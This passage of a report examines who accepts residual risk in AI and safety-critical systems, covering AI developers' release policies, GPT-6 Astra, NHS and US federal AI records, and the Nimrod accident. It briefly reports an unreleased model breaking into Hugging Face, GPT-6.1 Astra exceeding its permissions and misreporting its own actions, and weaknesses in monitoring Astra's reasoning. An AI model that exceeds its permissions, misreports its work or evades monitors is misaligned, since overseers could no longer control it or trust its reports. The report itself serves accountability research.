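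The exercise changed the decision. The team first restricted the agent to the staff who write the robots' code, then found that it still could not justify deployment. It turned instead to the less risky question of whether to keep investing in safeguards and evidence. It also listed 18 objections to its own safety case, 17 of them still unresolved. One objection was that nobody had explained the case's target of 1 in 10,000. The safety case was too immature for the team to analyze the remaining risk, so the trial never reached the point where someone would accept it.

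The trial also did not show that the method can be used to check whether a decision-maker understands the safety case. The team designed tests, such as finding errors that an expert had planted in the case or explaining the risks on one page to a production-line worker, but nobody took them. None of the participants was a real executive with a launch to approve. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive should justify trusting a technology chief who trusts the safety engineers.

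In one of the sample statements, a team member claimed to understand the safety argument well enough to support further investment, but listed three gaps on which that decision depended. One was how well the oversight controls worked, which the team member had not been able to measure. Under the method's rules, the team member had to resolve each gap, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. The tests were supposed to provide the justification for two of the three gaps, including the one about oversight controls.

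## What AI developers publish about their release decisions

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish some of their reasoning about risk. A frontier safety framework sets a company's general rules for assessing severe risks and approving releases. A system card describes one model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports that cover all its released models together. These documents are good evidence of what a company promised or disclosed, but weaker evidence of how it reached a decision, because the company that wrote them gains from the release.

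### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, in-house experts draft each risk report and the company asks other staff to look for gaps. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and any plans to develop or release models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

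Anthropic has two accepting officials whose positions are public. Both must approve the report, so either could presumably block it, but the procedure doesn't cover a disagreement between them. The policy protects staff who report violations from retaliation, but offers no similar protection to an officer who refuses to approve a release.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It could release a slightly more capable model while relying on an older report.

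OpenAI's main policy is the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal team of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision.

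In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. Its section on accepting residual risk follows the method in the EU's Code of Practice, with capability tiers, a safety margin and a written justification. If the residual risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved".

The second policy doesn't identify who gives that approval. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the law, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight for EU purposes. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on who governs releases.

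| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (policies of April 2025 and May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk or recommends | In-house experts, with feedback from other staff | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" |
| Role of the board | Hears afterwards, but must approve the report in one special case | A board committee oversees the process |
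| Who else learns of it | The Trust, at least 200 staff, and the public in redacted form | The EU's AI Office through a model report, and the public through a system card |

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its *Preparedness Framework* no longer suited the systems it was building and that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assess severe risks, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

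### Twelve frameworks compared

SaferAI, a research organisation, has compared the frameworks of 12 companies. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A quarter of the total score was for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The rest was for identifying, analysing and reducing risks. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

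| | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. The last row of the table shows what a company would score if it copied whichever competitor did best on each criterion. The gap between this score and companies' actual scores is widest for governance, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting rules that a competitor already has. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

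These results make it hard to identify who accepted the remaining risks at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta. Microsoft's framework mentioned a role similar to an executive risk officer but did not fully describe it. Google DeepMind relied more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta described in detail how a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, but scored only 15% on governance. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

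Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. An official applying such a threshold could accept almost any risk and still comply with the policy.

The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, another name for a system card. A careless company with a detailed policy would therefore score higher than a careful one with a short policy. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model.

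Rankings also depend on what the researchers count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more kinds of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The results are partly out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, and OpenAI published its second framework later.

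### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed limit

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI, an AI governance institute, explains in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

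Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now plans to adopt some safeguards regardless of what other companies do, and it recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. It does not commit to adopting the stricter ones on its own.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

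This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk that one company's models add to what other companies' models already create. Suppose five companies each offer a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 in 1,000. If one company withdrew its model, nine in ten of the people who would have misused it might switch to a competitor's. The withdrawal would then reduce the total risk by only 1 in 10,000. All five companies could truthfully report a marginal risk of 1 in 10,000, and their figures would add up to a tenth of the total.

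Ziosi and colleagues found that a total for risk was missing inside single companies, and it can therefore be missing across companies too. Each chief executive could accept a small marginal risk without anyone accepting the total risk.

Writing about several companies' earlier frameworks, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time", and the warning applies to the new policy too. They also argue that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards. A company that instead explains why a risk is worth taking can change its explanation from one report to the next without breaking any rule.

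On the other hand, a promise to pause is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and Anthropic has at least been open about the change. The new policy also requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, however small their marginal risk. In the example, each company would have to disclose that its model's risk was significant, even if withdrawing the model would make little difference.

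The other protection is that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This resembles the US military's rule that more senior officials must accept higher risks, but here the requirement depends on the type of argument used to justify going ahead, not the size of the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could accept a much larger risk by themselves if they justified it by the model's benefits alone.

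Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about how to interpret it, which would include whether the role of marginal risk was "major". The officer is also one of the two people whose approval is enough if the role was not major. It would be safer to let the Trust decide when its own approval is necessary.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know.

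### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a record of risk acceptance than most of what AI developers publish. The company's policy requires it to analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards for each type of threat, assess the overall risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. In later reports, Anthropic must revisit certain decisions to use models internally and disclose any goals for improving safety that it missed. The policy doesn't require a numerical estimate of the risk, so a reader may learn why Anthropic accepted the risk but not how large it was.

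Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

Outside reviewers could test those judgements. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But the policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders could not properly assess its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review of any report.

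The timing limits what an outside review can achieve. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision by then. Even when the board and the Trust must approve the report, they could do so before hearing from the reviewers. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing the outside review first.

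Anthropic also changed these checks between February and July 2026. An April update made the process more independent by giving the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But the February text called for "separate internal reviewers", whereas the July text requires only "comprehensive internal feedback". In February, all staff with regular security clearance were to receive the full report. By July, the company promised the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Judging a particular release therefore requires the version of the policy that applied on the release date.

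In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its own rules allowed, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It considered the added risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The disclosure was candid and the faults were small, but Anthropic was judging its own compliance and then relaxed a rule it had broken. Under the current policy, an outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, focusing on whether Anthropic followed its procedures rather than whether it made good decisions.

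### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability and tightened security around the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber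 features. The general release followed on 3 September.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Anyone whose computer ran software with similar flaws was exposed, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT.

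One of OpenAI's safeguards monitors every token, or fragment of text, for signs of dangerous activity. Constantin reported that it is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. It had covered all of Astra's work with software tools since 7 August. An alert after half an hour could stop a long attack but might come too late to stop a short one.

OpenAI also disclosed a risk that could weaken its safeguards. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering, and monitors can check it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. InfoQ reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on the subject, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The token-level monitoring uses signals inside the model, so it may still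 work when the written reasoning is uninformative.

It is much harder to find out who accepted these risks. OpenAI wrote its announcement in the name of the whole company ("Today, we are releasing GPT‑6 Astra"). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership would have made the decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. But that rule doesn't show whether the group recommended the release, objected to it or asked for conditions, or how much remaining risk the leadership thought it was accepting. OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra, although it had announced 16 days before the release that the framework no longer suited its systems.

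A system card published at release can also come too late for some of the people exposed to the risk. Earlier in 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Astra was not involved.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. No one could have made an informed decision to accept that risk, and Hugging Face was exposed to it before there was a release to approve.

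OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin only when a model is finished. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", and its initial guidelines are not yet a formal framework.

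### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had expected to use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, the following month. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its permissions and whether it accurately reported its actions.

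The cancellation is valuable evidence because public documents mostly record decisions to release, and a company that quietly drops a model has no system card to publish. It shows that OpenAI's process could stop a product shortly before launch, whereas in 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model only after people had started using it. A single case can't show how often OpenAI refuses to release a model, or whether it would have refused one that was further ahead of its competitors.

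Jain's explanation also doesn't establish who made the decision. The *Preparedness Framework* would assign it to OpenAI's leadership. However, the framework's High and Critical levels are based on what a model can do, while the two evaluations measured how it behaved, so the refusal could have come from the Safety Advisory Group's review or from a separate decision about product quality.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). If OpenAI had defined "the bar" by publishing the minimum scores on the two evaluations before it cancelled GPT-6.1, anyone could have checked whether the next model met it.

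### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives some of these promises legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that the law requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Without such a law, a company that ignored its policy would mainly risk its reputation.

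Whether a commitment is legally enforceable under SB 53 depends on which document counts as the developer's framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider practices, including those that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. The policy's rule that the board and the Trust must approve certain risk reports may therefore not be legally enforceable under SB 53.

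If OpenAI's leadership released a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, this would probably not violate the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which requires OpenAI to keep residual risk within acceptable levels and document its justification but doesn't require the group to agree. Releasing a model without a written justification would be a clearer breach. Even then the outcome would be uncertain because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

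The law could also discourage precise promises, because the state can more easily enforce a commitment to withhold any model above a stated error rate than a promise to keep risks "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments can create legal liability, but argue that this liability is part of the accountability frameworks should provide. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small compared with the possible harm. OpenAI's framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

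## Counts of how often the required records exist

Two sets of figures show how often organisations have the required records. One comes from researchers who asked English health organisations about their safety cases. The other is the US government's 2025 public inventory of its AI systems, which many agencies revised in April 2026, when a deadline for managing the riskiest systems passed.

### Safety cases in English health organisations

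No central body checks whether NHS organisations hold both required safety cases, the developer's and their own, for each digital tool. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests in early 2025 to 239 NHS organisations: 187 hospital and other provider trusts, 42 integrated care boards (which plan local services) and 10 ambulance trusts. Public bodies must answer such requests by law, and 204 had replied by June. Of these, 36 claimed exemptions. The researchers challenged the claims, and 13 of the 36 then gave at least some answers.

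The replies covered 14,747 tools in use. A product that 50 trusts use counts 50 times. Fewer organisations could say which safety cases they held, so each percentage has a different base:

| What organisations reported | Organisations that gave the data | Tools covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools in use | 178 | 14,747 | – |
| Both safety cases | 147 | 9,292 | 1,612 (17.3%) |
| Only the developer's | 143 | 8,560 | 746 (8.7%) |
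| Only the user organisation's | 147 | 9,014 | 415 (4.6%) |
| Neither | 143 | 8,536 | 5,982 (70.1%) |

Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 tools have neither safety case. They extrapolated this figure from the 5,982 such tools that organisations reported, assuming that the rest of the 14,747 had similar records. The true number could be higher if the organisations that couldn't answer keep worse records.

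The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its tools, compared with 17.3% for all tools together. The two figures can differ because some organisations have many more tools than others. For example, if one trust has both safety cases for 5 of its 10 tools (50%) and another has them for 10 of its 100 (10%), the median is 30%, but only 15 of the 110 tools (14%) have both.

The user organisation's safety case matters most for finding out who accepted a risk, but only about 22% of tools had one. For another 8.7%, the organisation held only the developer's safety case. A hospital that held only the developer's safety case for the allergy tool would have the developer's assumed catch rate, but no record that anyone had checked it.

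### What a missing safety case means

Most of these tools are not AI. The standards cover health IT in general, including electronic patient records and prescribing systems, and the researchers didn't count AI tools separately. AI tools might have more complete records than average, because some of the missing documents are for old software. One organisation told the researchers that it had started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades.

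A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably pose less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. They cite QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke, in which an error persisted for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have caught the error.

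A missing document doesn't prove that nobody considered the risk. One organisation said that suppliers should provide their safety cases by default but that it did not record them, so its tools could have been counted as lacking a developer's safety case even if the developer had written one. A hospital committee might also have discussed a tool at length and recorded its decision in meeting minutes. Without a safety case, though, it would be much harder to find out later what risk the committee had accepted.

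Some organisations may look better than they are because they decided for themselves which tools to count. A few trusts reported only three tools, while one reported 1,115. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). An organisation that did this could report full compliance while leaving out hundreds of other tools. Of the 13 organisations that reported both safety cases for every tool, eight were integrated care boards, which typically use about three tools each. The fully compliant trust with the most tools had 50.

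Experts also disagree about what to count. Oskrochi and colleagues treat medical devices as covered by the standards. But a hospital that followed Shahidipour's narrower reading would leave out standalone diagnostic software, the kind of AI tool that patients might want to know about.

The researchers did not assess the quality of the safety cases. They warn that some organisations barely adapt a template or adopt another organisation's safety case without tailoring it. The clinical safety officers who carry out the assessments typically have 9 to 12 hours of training, and may have to challenge senior managers during a purchase. Some of the 17.3% of tools with both documents could therefore still have risks that nobody properly assessed.

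### What the public can see in the US inventory

US federal agencies, apart from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many are plans, pilots or retired systems. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of the government's combined file, counts 1,040 as fully deployed. Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 as high-impact, and OMB requires the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact use to sign for it.

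That signature does not appear in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists every field that agencies may have to complete, including nine about risk for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Most of these nine are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system, completed an impact assessment or conducted an independent review. In one field, agencies describe the potential impacts in their own words. No field records who accepted the risk, when, or how large it was. One field is for a contact email address, but agencies may give a general address for public enquiries instead.

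The signature belongs in the impact assessment, but the public inventory shows only whether the agency says it has completed one. The assessments may be hard to obtain. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that the Department of Labor had a detailed assessment form but its actual assessment did not appear to be public.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. In the unofficial rebuild, only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses are listed with an established appeal process. Another 78 entries describe an appeal process as in progress, 34 say it does not apply, and 317 are blank. The 445 include systems that are not yet in operation, for which agencies don't have to fill in these fields. A blank could mean that the agency has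 no appeal process or that nobody filled in the field.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a US advocacy group, reviewed the first year of the rules and found that missing details and unclear risk classifications made accountability difficult to ensure. The number of agencies is also uncertain, since Government Executive counted 56 and Brookings 41.

### The April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline of 3 April and checked their inventories. The results varied widely:

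| Agency | What it said or posted |
|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, said it met every requirement, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
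| State | Retired one use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

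The agencies without updates include Justice and Homeland Security, which account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. One of Homeland Security's uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs. The lack of an update doesn't prove that the department lacked the safeguards, and a partial government shutdown had affected it for more than 50 days. However, agencies had had a year's notice, and many of the requirements resembled those in the previous administration's rules.

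The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs are more encouraging, because the deadline may have led the department to stop using some systems. But it is unclear from the withdrawals alone whether anyone refused to accept a risk. The department might have withdrawn a system because it failed a test, an official would not sign, or nobody had finished the paperwork.

These updates also make the government-wide totals unreliable. The combined file lists completed testing for only 45 high-impact uses across all agencies, whereas Veterans Affairs says it has met the requirements for 90 of its own. The file probably predates the department's update. The EPA revised its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) more than once; it was first released in February and has files dated April and May.

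Agencies could also have used waivers to skip a required practice openly. For *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, FedScoop found 20 compliance plans from 2025. Most described a process for granting waivers, but none listed a waiver that the agency had approved. In April, FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool at its Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department had also classed the tool, which searches documents for lessons from past work, as not high-impact, so it needed neither the review nor a waiver.

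### How a system stops being high-impact

Agencies have used reclassification far more than waivers. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that the inventory lists 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but officials decided were not.

Brookings also compared more than 1,000 uses that it could match by name and agency in the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept that status after the rules changed and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them systems that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time.

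Reclassifying a system formally removes every required practice, including the duty to accept the system's risk, yet the agency can keep using it. A waiver removes only the practices it names, so an agency in a hurry has good reason to prefer reclassification.

Reclassifying systems can also make an agency's compliance look better. Suppose an agency has ten high-impact systems and complete records for six of them, a compliance rate of 60%. If it reclassifies the other four as not high-impact, the rate rises to 100%, although all ten systems are still running and the agency has written no new records.

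Some reclassifications are reasonable. The two at the Department of Energy were Microsoft's Copilot office assistant and Copilot Studio, a tool for building similar assistants. If staff use them to draft emails, a signed acceptance of the risk to people's rights would add little.

The harder cases are systems that make a recommendation to a person who then decides. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this part of OMB's definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. But that test would also cover many systems that have only a minor influence.

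In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, applied the narrower test to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, because the AI is not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI summary and recommendation would probably strongly influence who gets the job.

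OPM's argument depends on officials doing the review. If an official with 200 applications to read mostly accepts the AI's recommendations, the AI has become the principal basis for the decision. But the agency no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that could reveal this. Before deciding how to classify the system, a more cautious agency could plant known errors in a sample of recommendations and count how many of them the officials catch.

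Agencies don't always explain why they exempt systems presumed to be high-impact. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security's January inventory already appeared to use this exemption heavily. A later update moved several more systems into the exempt group. One was Customs and Border Protection's "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" system, for which the agency gave no justification, according to FedScoop.

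### From counting records to judging decisions

The percentages from England and the United States are not comparable, because an English tool needed two safety cases to count as fully compliant, whereas a US federal tool needed answers in a set of fields, most of them multiple-choice. The English study is the harder test, because outsiders chose the questions and an undocumented tool lowered an organisation's score if the organisation listed it. In the US inventory, an agency can remove such a tool from the high-impact group. But the US inventory describes individual systems, so a journalist can question a particular classification, while Oskrochi and colleagues asked only for totals in the English study.

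Both sources are better evidence of missing records than of good decisions. When thousands of tools have no safety case, the problem is probably in how organisations buy and manage software, rather than in a few careless employees. But an official could have signed a completed record without reading it, or a month after the system went live. Neither source has the dates that would show late signing, and neither counts refusals. Auditors could learn more from a sample of signed assessments by comparing the date of each signature with the launch date, and the reviewer's objections with any changes the agency made.

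A count would miss the problems found at the US Small Business Administration. The agency had reported no high-impact AI uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already found that the agency published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, and that officials could not determine why there were no earlier ones.

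The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic relief loans. The inspector general considered this a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. Until the agency lists the pilot, a business owner whose loan the model flags would not find the system in the public inventory.

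## Accident investigations in aviation and automated driving

After a fatal accident, investigators read internal reports, question the people who signed them and study recordings. They can often find out what an official knew when accepting a risk, which can't be learned by counting completed records. Three unusually detailed investigations cover the fire that destroyed a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod in 2006, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian.

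Only the Uber car used machine learning. The Nimrod was a 1960s aircraft, and the flight-control software at fault in the 737 MAX followed fixed rules. The aircraft cases are still relevant to AI because a manufacturer, an outside checker and an operator each held part of the evidence about the risk.

The investigators had different powers. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure sent 12 requests for records about the 737 MAX and received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others, according to its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, had no statutory powers. It sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some staff from the ministry, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Pennington nevertheless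 had no doubt that the review was independent, given its conclusions and the fact that it named the people at fault.

### The Nimrod's open hazards

Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air pipe. The danger had grown in stages as manufacturers fitted the pipe in about 1969, added more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, that the crew could not reach the fire and that this part of the aircraft had no automatic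 system to put it out.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, had both labels, so the percentages overlap. For many of the open hazards, BAE had recommended only unspecified "further work".

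BAE therefore knew that much of the analysis was unfinished. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished when it handed over the work in 2004, and gave the impression that the others could sign it off. The ministry's team, which in Haddon-Cave's words "outsourced its thinking", did not read BAE's reports carefully. It relied on BAE's analysis and on QinetiQ to check it, but QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports.

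The team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, held delegated authority for the aircraft's airworthiness, so the Nimrod did have an official responsible for accepting its risks. But the ministry had removed the tier directly above his post, and Baber told the review he had felt "abandoned", according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior RAF officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Baber's team assigned a relatively junior person to manage the safety case.

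After the handover, the team classified the outstanding risks itself and recorded H73 as "Tolerable". In a survey of paperwork, this entry would count as complete because it described a particular hazard and a responsible team had made a decision about it. But nobody had properly assessed the hazard, and Haddon-Cave judged that the risk was plainly not tolerable. The entry was arguably worse than a blank, because a later reader would have assumed that someone had done the analysis.

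The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in writing the safety case, though they might well have improved it. Very few knew that it existed. A 1998 review of the fleet's airworthiness had warned of low staffing, declining experience and the dangers of keeping old aircraft flying with fewer resources. In the notes of a meeting that September, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later, junior staff at Kinloss raised many of the same concerns with Haddon-Cave.

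Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible, since H73 was already on the list and a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. But someone would still have had to pay for a modification or stop the aircraft from refuelling in mid-air. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and a better safety case might not have changed their minds.

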